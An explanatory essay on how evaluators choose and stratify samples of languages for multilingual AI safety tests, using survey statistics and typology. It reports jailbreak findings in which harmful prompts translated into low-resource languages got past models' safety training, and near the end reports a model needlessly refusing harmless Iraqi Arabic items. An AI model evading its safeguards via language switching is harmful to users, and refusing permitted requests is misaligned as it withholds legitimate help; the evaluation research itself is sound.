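# Choosing a stratified sample of languages for AI safety evaluation

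## Why a multilingual safety test depends on which languages are chosen

An AI safety evaluator draws a stratified sample of languages by sorting a long list of languages into groups and then choosing a shorter list from those groups. People speak more than 7,000 languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20. Yet evaluators usually want to draw conclusions about a model's behaviour "outside English" or "across languages", which includes far more languages than they tested. How far they can generalize depends on how they chose the languages. Linguists who compare grammars worldwide have written about the same problem since the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

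### What a safety test measures

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of writing and then, in a shorter stage called safety training, trains it to refuse requests for harmful help. A safety test measures how well the safety training worked. The evaluator needs a set of harmful prompts (requests the model should refuse) and a human or automatic judge to label each answer.

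*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a good example of a multilingual safety test. Native speakers translated 315 harmful English prompts into nine other languages, including Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese, which makes 3,150 prompts with the English originals. Deng and colleagues sent these to ChatGPT and GPT-4, machine-translated the answers into English and had GPT-4 label each one safe, unsafe or invalid (unrelated or incoherent). The *unsafe rate* in a language is the share of all answers in that language that are labelled unsafe. Other papers call it the attack success rate or the jailbreak success rate, a jailbreak being a prompt that gets a model past its safety training. In a pilot with 30 languages, GPT-4's labels closely matched those of human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Cohen's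 kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and equals 1 when two judges always agree.

The denominator of the unsafe rate includes incoherent answers, which strongly affects comparisons between languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, sorted GPT-4's answers by hand into harmful, refused and unclear. In Scots Gaelic, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 43 percent of the prompts and refused 45 percent. In Hmong, it gave harmful answers to only 29 percent but refused fewer than 5 percent. The other two thirds of the Hmong answers were unclear, often because GPT-4 had just named the language or translated the prompt. An answer that is neither harmful nor a refusal is a *deflected response*, and a language with many of them can have a low unsafe rate because the model understood little.

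The choice of languages also affects measurement error, because AI judges make more mistakes in some languages than in others. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test in which government AI safety institutes compared an AI judge's labels with those of human annotators in ten languages. The labels differed for 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese and 15.0 percent in Telugu, and for more than 5 percent in six of the ten languages.

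Evaluators repeat the test across languages because a model learns its abilities and learns to refuse harmful requests at different stages of training. It learns many languages from its general training text. Safety training rarely happens outside English, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and where it does, it covers only a handful of high-resource languages (those with plenty of digital text). A model that refuses a request in English may therefore not refuse it in Bengali. Bengali speakers may then get harmful answers without seeking them, and anyone with a translation tool can make requests in a language they do not speak.

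In 2023, Yong and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 0.96 percent for GPT-4 in English and 53.08 percent in Zulu. Newer models differ even in the direction of this gap. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations failed most often in English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reran MultiJail on 13 recent models and found that low-resource languages ranged from 1.5 points safer to 17.4 points less safe than high-resource ones, depending on the model. A multilingual average therefore depends on which languages are tested, and the same change of languages can raise one model's average and lower another's.

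### Universe, frame and sample

In 1978 the linguist Alan Bell brought three terms from survey statistics into the comparison of languages. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2026) applies them to testing language technology. For a safety test, the *sampling universe* is all the languages the safety claim is supposed to cover. The *sampling frame* is the set of languages the evaluator could test in practice. The *sample is* the set of languages from the frame that the evaluator does test.

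The institutes said they ran their joint test because developers deploy frontier models globally, so its universe is at least every language in which people use such models. Its frame was much smaller, because the institutes needed fluent speakers to check translations and annotate answers. That limited them to languages that people at the nine participating offices knew well. They sampled ten languages from that frame: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The sample has the spread of higher- and lower-resourced languages that Vij and colleagues wanted, but it includes no indigenous language of the Americas or Australia, although Canada and Australia both took part.

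Careful sampling can make a sample more representative of its frame, but it can't correct for languages missing from the frame, because a language with no translator has no chance of being selected. This problem is much smaller in ordinary surveys. Statistics Canada's survey guide, *3.2 Sampling*, asks for a complete and up-to-date frame, and gives an example in which the people left out make up about 2 percent of the target population. Meta's translation model NLLB supports 200 languages. An evaluator who tested all of them would still leave out about 97 percent of the world's languages, though a far smaller share of its speakers.

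A multilingual safety test can mislead when its conclusions cover languages outside the set it sampled from. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark with prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, reports that most of 14 models are "modestly less safe on non-English prompts", although its figures show seven of the 14 scoring lower. "Non-English" covers thousands of languages, but the evidence comes from three, all with abundant text, so it doesn't show how safe the models are in Thai or Zulu. The benchmark also compares English with an average over all four languages, including English, which shrinks the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, falls from 0.65 in English to 0.53 on that average, on a scale where 1 is safest. Since every language contributed the same number of prompts, its average over Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese alone must be about 0.49.

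A *convenience sample* is a set of languages chosen because data, translators or tools are available for them. *Phenomenon-Based Language Sampling* (Miestamo, 2025) notes that convenience comes in degrees, since a researcher can choose among the available languages to make the list reasonably balanced without following a strict method. The joint test's ten languages fit this description fairly well.

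The best measurement of how much a convenience sample can mislead comes from a task unrelated to safety, sorting Bible verses into six topics. Ploeger and colleagues had test data for this task in 1,506 languages. Their convenience sample was the 20 languages most common in earlier papers that claimed a diverse selection. The base version of XLM-R, a widely used multilingual model, scored 56.8 percent on those 20 languages and 11.0 percent across all 1,506. Much of that drop must come from languages absent from the model's training text, but convenience samples still gave too high a score when Ploeger and colleagues sampled only from languages the model had trained on.

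The direction of the error is harder to predict for safety. Convenience samples over-represent languages with plenty of text. They will make a model look safer than it is if it fails most in a language with less text, such as Swahili, and more dangerous than it is if it fails most in English, as all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok did in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

### Strata

A *stratum* (plural *strata*) is a group of languages in the frame that share a property, such as the amount of training text, the script, the family or the number of speakers. The evaluator takes a set number of languages from each stratum. Statistics Canada's *Sample design* describes stratification as dividing a population into subsets and selecting an independent sample within each.

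Suppose a sampling frame holds 20 languages, 8 with plenty of text and 12 with little (these numbers are invented). Two evaluators test the same model with the same prompts, one using the languages on list A and the other using those on list B.

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rates, languages with plenty of text | 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% | 1%, 3% |
| Unsafe rates, languages with little text | 12% | 10%, 12%, 14% |
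| Average over the five languages | 4% | 8% |

Neither evaluator has made a mistake. Both found an average of 2 percent for languages with plentiful text and 12 percent for languages with scarce text. Their lists differ only in the share of languages they take from each group. List B takes two languages from the group of 8 and three from the group of 12, the same proportions as in the frame, so its average is a fair estimate for the whole frame. List A takes only one language in five from the group of 12.

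The evaluator with list A can repair the figure by weighting each group's rate by that group's share of the frame:

(8/20 × 2%) + (12/20 × 12%) = 8%

The correction is unreliable, though, because it rests on a single language with little text. If that language had been the one with a rate of 14 percent, the result would have been 9.2 percent. If list A had contained no language with little text, there would have been no way to calculate the missing rate.

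Choosing languages at random from the whole frame does not remove this danger. A random draw of five from these 20 would miss one of the two groups about one time in 18. Stratified random sampling prevents this, because the evaluator first divides the frame into strata and then draws at random within each one. Miestamo says linguists commonly aim for this but can rarely do it, because so many languages lack usable sources. Evaluators of language models will often have the same problem.

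### Grouping before or after the choice

Strata constrain the choice only if the evaluator fixes them before choosing languages. The reverse order is much more common. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024) examined 110 language technology papers that describe their languages as typologically diverse, meaning roughly that the languages differ in structure. Many of these papers offered no justification. Most of the rest described how varied the chosen languages were, but not how they were chosen. Goel and colleagues (2022) described a set containing only English, French and Spanish as typologically diverse.

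An evaluation can truthfully report that its languages span five families (a family is the largest group of languages shown to share a common ancestor) even if family played no part in choosing them. Suppose an evaluator is choosing five languages from a list of 20, which has four from each of five families. There are 15,504 possible selections. If the evaluator decides beforehand to take one language per family, 1,024 remain, and drawing the language at random within each family leaves the evaluator no control over which of these is used. An evaluator who chooses the languages first can take any of the 15,504 selections and then look for a property, such as family, script or continent, that makes the selection sound varied.

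Two samples of languages can look similarly varied by their number of families and scripts but produce very different unsafe rates. Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the same 520 prompts in several languages. The average unsafe rate was 2.0 percent across English, Italian, Ukrainian, Mandarin and Arabic, which span three families and four scripts. It was 15.7 percent across English, Italian, Bengali, Thai and Zulu, which span three families and three scripts.

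Grouping languages by family in advance would not have distinguished these two lists either. To do that, the strata have to be based on a property that correlates with the unsafe rate. For GPT-4 in 2023, that property was the amount of text in each language. Fixing the groups early prevents the evaluator from choosing them to suit the results, but it doesn't ensure that they are relevant to the unsafe rate. Statistics Canada ties the choice of strata to the survey's objectives and to how the quantity of interest is distributed.

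Grouping languages early also reveals omissions that would otherwise go unmentioned. If an evaluator planned to take two languages from a stratum but found translators for only one, everyone can see that the sample is one language short.

A researcher who already has results for many languages can still soundly draw a smaller, balanced subset if an explicit rule decides which languages stay in. Miestamo calls this a posteriori sampling.

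### The order of decisions

The evaluator first decides what the test is for, because the purpose determines which languages make a good sample. A team looking for a model's worst failures wants a variety sample, which includes as many different kinds of language as possible. A team testing whether some property of languages causes failures wants a probability sample, whose languages are as independent of one another as possible. The evaluator then builds the frame, a list of every language for which prompts, translators and a trustworthy judge exist or could exist within the budget. Sorting languages into strata comes after this step, because the evaluator can't sample from a group that has no languages in the frame.

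The next step is allocation, which means deciding how many languages to include from each stratum and how many prompts to use in each language. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers, with full coverage for a set of high-priority languages, basic coverage for more, and a minimum safety floor for low-resource ones. It suggests including more languages in adversarial testing because an attacker can use any language, even one that few people ordinarily use with the model.

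The evaluator should decide how to report results before seeing them. The Forum recommends figures for each language instead of a single aggregate score, and evidence from South Asia suggests also publishing the safety label for each prompt in each language. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) gave ten models the same prompts in 12 Indic languages and found that the safety judgments agreed across languages only 12.8 percent of the time. A model can have the same unsafe rate in two languages while failing on different prompts in each, and readers can discover this only from the prompt-level labels.

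## Deciding what the sample must show

An evaluator may want to know how often a model fails in a typical language, whether some property of languages makes failure more likely, or whether the model fails badly in any language. Typologists, the linguists who compare languages worldwide, have a different kind of sample for each question.

### Random, probability and variety samples

The simplest way to estimate a typical rate is to draw languages by lot. In a *simple random sample*, a computer picks from a list and every language has the same chance. The share of sampled languages in which a model fails badly then estimates the share in the whole list. If the true share is p and the evaluator draws n languages from a long list, the standard error (roughly, how far the estimate tends to fall from the truth) is

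√(p(1 − p) / n)

Halving the standard error takes four times as many languages. If p is 30 percent, for example, ten languages give a standard error of 14.5 percentage points and forty give 7.2.

Typologists rarely sample this way. Miestamo notes that the result would not be balanced. The obvious reason is that large families contain so many languages that they would fill much of any random sample. This imbalance is fine if the evaluator wants a rate across languages as they are, but it is a problem if the evaluator wants to explain that rate.

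The linguist Matthew Dryer made this point in 1989 about an earlier sample by Tomlin, which contained 33 Bantu languages (quoted in Guzmán Naranjo and Becker 2021, *Statistical bias control in typology*). Dryer accepted that the sample gave reliable estimates of how common each word order is. But it could not show whether human languages in general lean towards one order, because the Bantu languages are closely related and so are not 33 independent pieces of evidence. About 40 percent of all languages with subject-verb-object order belong to Niger-Congo, the family that includes Bantu. Dryer argued that subject-verb-object order would be much rarer without the historical accidents that made this family so large.

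Typologists build a *probability sample* to avoid this problem. Its languages should be unrelated and have no history of contact, so that each counts as an independent case in a statistical test. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker describe it as the design for researchers who already know what values a feature can take and want to find the tendency behind their distribution. Perkins's 1980 sample of 50 languages combined a classification of languages with one of cultures, so that the speakers would be culturally independent too.

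To test whether an uncommon script, for example, raises the unsafe rate, a safety team might use a sample in which a family of three languages counts as much as a family of 300. The team could also use this sample to estimate a typical unsafe rate, but the estimate would describe a typical language family rather than a typical language.

The search for failures calls for a *variety sample*, which Miestamo traces to a 1993 paper by Rijkhoff and colleagues. Miestamo and two colleagues wrote in 2016 that such a sample should reveal "even the rarest strategies or types of expression" (quoted in Guzmán Naranjo and Becker). Until the late 1970s, many linguists believed that no language puts the object first in the sentence. Then they learned of object-initial languages, spoken mainly in the Amazon. The median object-initial language has 750 speakers, compared with about 5,000 for languages overall.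 A sample of large, well-described languages would have confirmed the mistake however many languages it contained, and a safety test restricted to widely spoken languages could miss a failure in the same way.

A larger variety sample is always better, but balance matters too. Suppose a sampling frame has 200 languages in 20 groups of ten, and a model fails badly throughout one group and nowhere else. A simple random draw of 20 languages misses that group about one time in three, and a draw of 40 still misses it one time in ten. Drawing one language from each group takes only 20 languages and always includes the failing group. Linguists have developed formal methods for spreading a sample this way, some using quotas based on family trees and others using distances between grammars.

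The drawback of a variety sample is that its plain average doesn't estimate anything useful. Basque, which has no known relatives, might count as much as the whole Austronesian family, which has hundreds of languages. Weighting each group by its share of the sampling frame can correct this, but a single language may then represent hundreds.

### Independence against coverage

When a sample is small, choosing languages from different families and different parts of the world serves both independence and coverage. As the sample grows, the two goals conflict because each new language adds coverage but will eventually be a relative or neighbour of one already included. Miestamo and Sinnemäki (2025) report in *Sampling matters* that probability samples therefore tend to stop at about 100 languages, and refer to a 1989 paper by Perkins on sample size. Variety samples can run to several hundred.

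The dataset that Guzmán Naranjo and Becker used covers 158 language families. The number of independent languages a sample can include is smaller than the number of families, because unrelated languages also borrow from each other, as they have in the Balkans and the Ethiopian highlands.

Survey statistics has a formula for what related languages are worth. If a sample takes m languages from every family, and r is the correlation between unsafe rates within a family, then n languages carry about as much information about the overall average as

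n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Suppose an evaluator tests 40 languages, four from each of ten families, and r is 0.5. The result is 16. Testing one language per family would have given ten, so the other 30 languages have added the equivalent of six. A statistical test that treats all 40 as independent will understate the standard error by more than a third, and may announce an effect that is not there.

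Whether languages count as statistically independent matters little to a team looking for failures. If a model gives harmful answers in both Zulu and Xhosa, a statistician may count the two results as little more than one observation, but the failures affect two communities, and the developer needs to know about both.

In safety evaluation, languages can also be linked in ways that typologists don't worry about. Two unrelated languages may have similar unsafe rates because the model learned both from the same kind of website, or because the same poor translation tool produced both sets of prompts. A sample with one language per family may therefore still not be independent.

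### Two meanings of "probability sample"

In survey statistics, a "probability sample" is one drawn so that every language in the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Typologists use the same term for a sample whose languages should be as independent of each other as possible. A sample can easily meet one definition without meeting the other.

Suppose a frame holds ten languages: Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, French, Romanian, Swahili, Thai, Japanese, Finnish and Cuzco Quechua. The first five descend from Latin and belong to one family, Indo-European. The other five belong to five other families. An evaluator who wants five languages could choose them in any of these ways.

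| Method | Languages | Known chances? | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw lots among all ten | Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, French, Romanian (an unlucky draw) | Yes, 1 in 2 for each | No |
| Choose by hand | Swahili, Thai, Japanese, Finnish, Cuzco Quechua | No | Yes, as far as the frame allows |
| Draw five of the six families, then one language from each | For example Italian, Swahili, Thai, Japanese, Finnish | Yes, 1 in 6 for each descendant of Latin, 5 in 6 for the rest | Yes, as far as the frame allows |

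The draw of five descendants of Latin has only a 1 in 252 chance of occurring, but it would be a proper probability sample in the survey sense. The hand-picked list is good by typological standards, but the evaluator can't use it to calculate a margin of error for the frame, because nobody knows what chance each language had of being selected.

Drawing families first, then languages within them, meets both definitions. Languages have unequal chances of selection, which is allowed as long as the evaluator knows those chances and corrects for them. To calculate an average for the frame, the evaluator weights each result by the inverse of the language's chance of selection, so Italian would count five times as much as Thai. An evaluator can also make the chances unequal on purpose, for example by selecting languages in proportion to their number of speakers.

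Typologists had good reason to give up on random selection with known chances, since they cannot sample languages that died out unrecorded. Bickel (2010), in *Quantitative Methods in Typology*, asked how anyone can generalize to all human languages without random sampling, when at least 500,000 languages have existed and linguists know about 500. A safety claim concerns languages that people use now, so an evaluator can list them in a sampling frame and draw from it. Random selection with known chances is therefore more practical in safety testing than in typology, although it supports conclusions only about the languages in the frame.

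### Choosing languages because they failed before

Some features of language are so rare that a balanced worldwide sample would consist mostly of languages without them. Switch reference, for example, marks whether the next clause has the same subject. Many Papuan and Australian languages have it, as do languages in a few other regions, but it is almost absent elsewhere. A linguist studying how it works does better to start from languages known to have it. Miestamo calls this *phenomenon-based sampling*.

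Linguists often call a sample of languages chosen for a shared feature a convenience sample, but Miestamo objects to the label because finding the languages can take a systematic search. Balance still matters in such a sample, but only among languages that have the feature. One team studying noun incorporation, in which a noun becomes part of the verb, took about 250 languages reported in earlier work to have it and chose 50 from different families.

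The universe of such a study is every language with the feature, including those where no one has noticed it yet, but the frame contains only the known cases. The sample can therefore show how the feature varies, but not how common it is. In a 2022 study, Inglese examined a variety sample of 400 languages for middle voice, a marking often used for actions that affect the person doing them, and found it in 105. Inglese then added 24 other languages with middle marking, to make 129. The count of 105 in 400 gives some idea of how widespread middle marking is, but the set of 129 does not, because it includes only languages that have it.

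A list of languages in which earlier models failed is the safety equivalent. Yong and colleagues found high rates of unsafe responses from GPT-4 in Zulu and Scots Gaelic in 2023, so a developer might retest each new model in both. This is a good way to track a known fault, and it takes less work than a broad survey. But the average over such a list can't be used as a general rate, because the list excludes languages in which the earlier model did well. The list will also miss new faults. One based on GPT-4's failures in 2023 would leave out English, where some newer models fail most often.

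Retesting can also make a model look repaired when nothing has changed. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 10 percent in each of 50 languages, and an evaluator sends it 100 prompts in each. By chance, the five highest measured rates will average about 15 percent. If the evaluator retests those five languages with new prompts, the average will drop to about 10 percent. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The evaluator can guard against it by also running the old model on the new prompts.

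### Whether a statistical model can replace careful sampling

Probability samples leave out some languages for which data exist, so that family ties and contact between languages don't distort a statistical test. Laura Becker and Matías Guzmán Naranjo have argued that it is better to keep all the data and use a statistical model to estimate how much of the similarity between languages comes from ancestry and contact.

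Their earlier paper shows how this works. Linguists had often reported that languages that put the object before the verb prefer suffixes to prefixes. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker tested this on 780 languages. Their model gives each small group of languages its own baseline preference for suffixes or prefixes, and forces the baselines to be similar for groups that are close together in the family tree. It handles contact with a Gaussian process, which ties together languages that are close on the map. For two languages at distance d, the strength of the tie is

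α² exp(−d² / 2ρ²)

where α sets the overall strength and ρ sets how quickly it fades. At distance ρ the tie is at 61 percent of its maximum, and at three times that distance it has almost vanished, at 1 percent.

In the raw counts, languages that put the object before the verb clearly tend to use suffixes. Once the model accounts for language family and region, word order has no clear effect. A probability sample of 100 languages would have left out 680 of the 780, along with the information about how similar related languages are.

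Miestamo and Sinnemäki accept most of this. They agree that modelling controls bias more accurately than sampling does, and Miestamo has written elsewhere that modelling has made probability sampling "more or less obsolete". But they disagree that a convenience sample is then good enough. A sample has to represent the variation among languages as well as control bias, and a model can take over only the second task.

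Their example compares two samples of 200 languages. One is spread fairly evenly over 50 to 100 families on different continents. The other has 190 Austronesian languages and 10 Tupian languages from South America. They admit that no typologist would use the lopsided sample, but they argue that no statistical method could make it represent the world's languages. This seems right. The 190 languages give a very precise estimate of the Austronesian average, but the sample has only one comparison, between Austronesian and Tupian, from which to estimate how much families differ. Any prediction for a Bantu or a Turkic language would rest on the modeller's assumptions.

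Miestamo and Sinnemäki also question the contact term, because geographic distance is only a proxy for social contact and neighbouring communities sometimes make their languages more different on purpose. A safety evaluator would find contact even harder to measure, because the relevant links between languages may depend on training data that the developer has not published.

In the end the two sides held similar views. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker had written in 2021 that their method makes strict probability sampling unnecessary only if the sample is a variety sample large enough to cover different areas and families. In the 2025 exchange they agreed that statistics can't make up for missing variety, and explained that they objected only to probability sampling. Miestamo and Sinnemäki propose drawing a large variety sample and then controlling for bias with a model.

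### What this means for a test of ten languages

That proposal assumes a sample of hundreds. With ten languages from ten families, a model cannot separate the effect of a family from the peculiarities of the one language that represents it. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker had this problem with isolates, languages that have no known relatives, and had to build a strong assumption into their model to stop it from fitting each isolate too closely. In a well-spread sample of ten, every language is in effect an isolate. Five pairs of related languages would give the model a little information for separating the two effects, but would halve the number of families covered. Extra prompts would make the rate in each language more precise, but wouldn't solve the problem, because the sample would still have only ten languages.

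Ten languages are too few for a useful estimate of how often a model fails across languages, so the sample's value depends almost entirely on which languages are chosen. Suppose the evaluator draws ten at random from a long list and the model fails badly in none of them. If the model failed badly in 26 percent of the languages on the list, this result would still occur about one time in 20. The evaluator can therefore set an upper limit of only about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and can't calculate even that limit if the ten languages were picked by hand.

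Ten languages are somewhat more useful for finding failures. In the invented frame of 20 groups, choosing ten groups at random and taking one language from each gives a 50 percent chance of including the group where the model fails, compared with 41 percent for a simple random draw of ten languages. An evaluator can probably gain more by starting with the groups where earlier tests suggest failure is most likely.

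For most tests of this size, the best use of the money is a variety sample that favours languages where safety is suspected to be weak. Separate figures for each language matter even more than usual with this kind of sample, because an average would depend on how many weak languages it included.

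## Listing the languages that can be tested

An evaluator builds a sampling frame by listing the languages a safety claim covers and then removing the ones that nobody can test. The second step removes most of the world's languages. These tend to have few speakers, little writing and no official status, and many come from New Guinea, South America or sub-Saharan Africa, so the frame differs from the original list in fairly predictable ways.

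### Three safety claims and the languages each covers

A developer may claim that a model is safe in every language it officially supports. The languages to sample from are then those on the developer's own list, which is easy to find but which the developer can easily shorten. In the joint test by government institutes, one of the two models officially supported several languages, including French, Japanese and Korean. The other officially supported only English, although Vij and colleagues report that it showed some ability in other languages. Testing a claim about that model's supported languages would require only English.

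A claim about harm to ordinary users covers the languages they use with the model. Only the company running the service has the conversation logs, and it needs software to identify the language of each message. *CommonLID* (2026), a study of such software, warns that religious text is often the only training material for under-served languages, and that identification models trained on it do not generalize to other kinds of writing. Chat messages in those languages may therefore go uncounted. The logs also miss people who switched to English because the model handled their own language badly.

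A claim that nobody can get harmful help by changing language covers every language the model understands. This set is the hardest to list because a model can understand a language partially. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation system from Meta that gives better than trivial results when translating from 1,600 languages but understands only a little over 400 "sufficiently well". An evaluator could list either number of languages, depending on how much understanding they require. Many models can also interpret languages they cannot write, so a developer who looks only at the languages a model writes will miss some.

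In the joint test, Cantonese was not on either model's official language list. Both models seemed to understand the prompts, but one answered entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42 percent of the time.

Safety results alone don't show which languages a model understands, because a low unsafe rate may come from refusals or from deflections, in which the model says it can't read the language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) labeled deflections separately and found that both kinds of response produced low rates of harm. Four closed-weight models refused in all 426 of their audited answers in Lao and Haitian Creole.

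An evaluator can get a partial list of the languages a model understands by asking it to translate harmless sentences into English and keeping each language in which it reaches a fixed score. The list is partial because this works only for languages that have test sentences. The safety claim should name the languages that passed, because "any language the model understands" includes others that nobody has checked.

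### Languages without a grammar

The usual starting point is Glottolog, a catalogue from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology. Glottolog's *About Languoids* (2026) counted 8,238 entries on 2 March 2026. Of these, 7,674 are spoken languages that a community uses, or once used, as its first language. Another 227 are sign languages, 87 are pidgins and 4 are mixed languages. The remaining 246 include artificial languages and languages that left too little data to be classified. Some entries are extinct languages, which the evaluator can remove without excluding any users.

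The next list, Grambank, is a database of 195 grammatical features that describes 2,467 language varieties, about a third as many as the spoken languages in Glottolog. This figure is a little high because some entries are groups of languages, such as Oceanic. Ploeger and colleagues removed these groups and any language missing more than a quarter of its features. A language drops out at this stage mainly because no linguist has described it fully enough.

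Typologists have found this kind of bias in their own data. The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) maps grammatical features, using a core sample of 200 languages for most maps. Hammarström, in *Sampling and genealogical coverage in WALS*, found that the core sample included too many Eurasian languages and too few South American and Papuan ones. The atlas's largest sample, of 1,370 languages, had too many North American languages and again too few from South America and New Guinea. Hammarström compared the samples with the set of language families that already had adequate descriptions, so a lack of grammars can't explain the imbalance.

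Drawing languages at random from WALS would, on average, reproduce its bias, and choosing the best-documented languages would make that bias worse. Ploeger and colleagues criticise an earlier sampling method on these grounds, because whenever two languages were too similar, it discarded the one with less coverage in WALS.

Most of this loss is avoidable in a safety test. A model can answer prompts in a language that has no published grammar, so the evaluator needs a grammatical profile only to stratify the sample by grammar. Languages without a profile can stay in the frame, grouped by the family and location listed in Glottolog. Glottolog's GlottoScope tool shows how endangered each language is and how fully linguists have described it, so the evaluator can easily check whether the frame leans towards well-studied languages.

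### Test text and machine translation

Evaluators also look for text with the same content in many languages to check how well a model or translation program handles each language. The best-known collection, FLORES-200, consists of sentences from Wikimedia articles and contains no harmful prompts. *GlotLID* (2023) counted 196 distinct languages in it, or 204 combinations of language and script. Its successor, FLORES+, covers 225 varieties according to *OpenLID-v3* (2026).

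A language enters this collection when somebody has the time and money to do the translation. The first version, in 2019, covered only Nepali and Sinhala, each paired with English. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) recounts that large projects then widened the collection and that small teams have since added languages such as Erzya and Emakhuwa. Sena, which about 2 million people speak in Mozambique, had no entry until *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation* (Ali, Mateus and Mangue, 2026) produced one.

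Bible translations cover many more languages, and Alastruey and colleagues used them to test 1,560. But their language is often old and formal, so a good score on the Gospel of John is weak evidence that a model understands an ordinary request. Scores on both collections may also be too high, because developers often train models on the same text.

Machine translation can cover more languages than FLORES+, so the number of languages doesn't fall at every stage. A safety test requires translating prompts into the language being tested and answers into a language the judge can read. Meta's system translates from 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200, and the quality of its translations into them varies widely. A language is therefore more likely to drop out because nobody can produce the prompts than because nobody can read the answers.

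Commercial products have favoured large languages with institutional support, especially European ones. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) reports that in late 2021 Google Translate included 41 percent of the 217 languages that had both large populations and institutional support, but only one of 2,162 small endangered languages. Coverage also varied by region. Of the large institutional languages missing from two popular multilingual models, 51 percent were African. Three quarters of the smaller or less established languages in those models were European.

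Coverage has grown since then, but quality is still uneven. In September 2026, Ali and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to translate from Portuguese and scored the results with spBLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The model scored 21.4 when translating into Tsonga, a South African language, and 9.9 into Sena.

### Translators and judges

Human translators can replace machine translation, but they are hard to find, again more so for some languages than others. Alastruey and colleagues explain that where young people have moved to the cities, the most fluent speakers of a small language are often older people whose second language is the national one. Younger speakers know more English but are less fluent in the small language. An evaluator who advertises for translators from English into K'iche', a language of Guatemala, may therefore find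 nobody suitable, even though many people could translate from Spanish.

Preparing the prompts in Spanish, French or Portuguese would put such languages back on the list. Ali and colleagues did this with Portuguese, using two trained linguists per language and a platform that also worked offline. They acknowledge that the intermediate translation may add errors.

A language model used to translate test prompts may refuse to translate harmful ones. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of image generators, used a safety-trained model to translate harmful prompts into dialects, and the model's refusals removed far more prompts from the most graphic categories than from others. The dialects stayed in the sampling frame, but with a milder set of prompts. The study kept only prompts that existed in all five of its English dialects, which made the dialects comparable but did not restore the missing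 prompts.

Finally, a person or a model has to judge the answers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a multilingual safety classifier, covers 46 languages, but it covers Hindi only in Devanagari script. Meta's OmniTOX covers 1,600 languages, but Alastruey and colleagues report its accuracy for only 30. It also detects toxic language rather than harmful help, and polite instructions for a crime may contain no toxic words.

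General-purpose models can read many more languages, but few people have checked how well they judge in them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual settings. None included an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only sub-Saharan languages were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba. In 23 of the papers, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English, where the check was least needed.

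In the joint test, the AI judge missed Farsi refusals that did not come at the start of a reply. Refusals in Farsi often follow an explanation because a blunt "no" would be impolite. The judge of the replies to the test's Cantonese prompts also had to read English and Mandarin, because the models mostly replied in those languages.

The languages that drop off the list may be the ones where a model does worst. *LSR* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four Nigerian languages. Igala, which has about 2 million speakers and isn't in the established benchmarks, had the lowest refusal rate, about 35 percent compared with 90 percent in English. Hausa's rate was 40 percent, but with only 14 prompts per language, the difference between Hausa and Igala is about one prompt. The gap between Igala and English is too large to dismiss.

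### What counts as one language

Glottolog treats two forms of speech as separate languages if their speakers can't understand each other. Meta's team instead starts from the three-letter ISO 639-3 codes and counts each script separately, so Mandarin appears twice, in traditional and in simplified characters. FLORES-200 mixes languages with varieties of those languages. According to *GlotLID*, FLORES-200 has nine varieties of Arabic and lists both Akan and Twi, although Twi is a variety of Akan. Akan is a *macrolanguage*, an entry that groups several closely related varieties, so listing it beside Twi gives Twi speakers two chances of having their language selected.

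These decisions strongly affect a random draw. If an evaluator draws ten of the 196 languages in FLORES-200, the chance of getting at least one variety of Arabic is 38 percent. If the evaluator first merges the nine varieties into one entry, the chance falls to 5 percent.

Merging the varieties of Arabic into one entry creates a different problem. The evaluator will probably test that entry in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, but people mostly talk in regional varieties. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) put 8,270 harmful prompts into Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. The models ranked in roughly the same order of safety in all six. But a model's rate of unsafe responses in Standard Arabic didn't predict whether its rate would rise or fall in a dialect, or by how much. One entry may therefore be enough to rank models, but not to estimate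 how often they fail.

Dialects can also cause needless refusals. In *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic, Claude Fable 5 refused the same seven harmless items in each of three runs, and the stated reason was a block on cyberattack content. It refused nothing in Standard Arabic, and none of the other 26 systems refused anything. A good compromise is to give Arabic one entry in the main draw and then choose a variety of Arabic at random.

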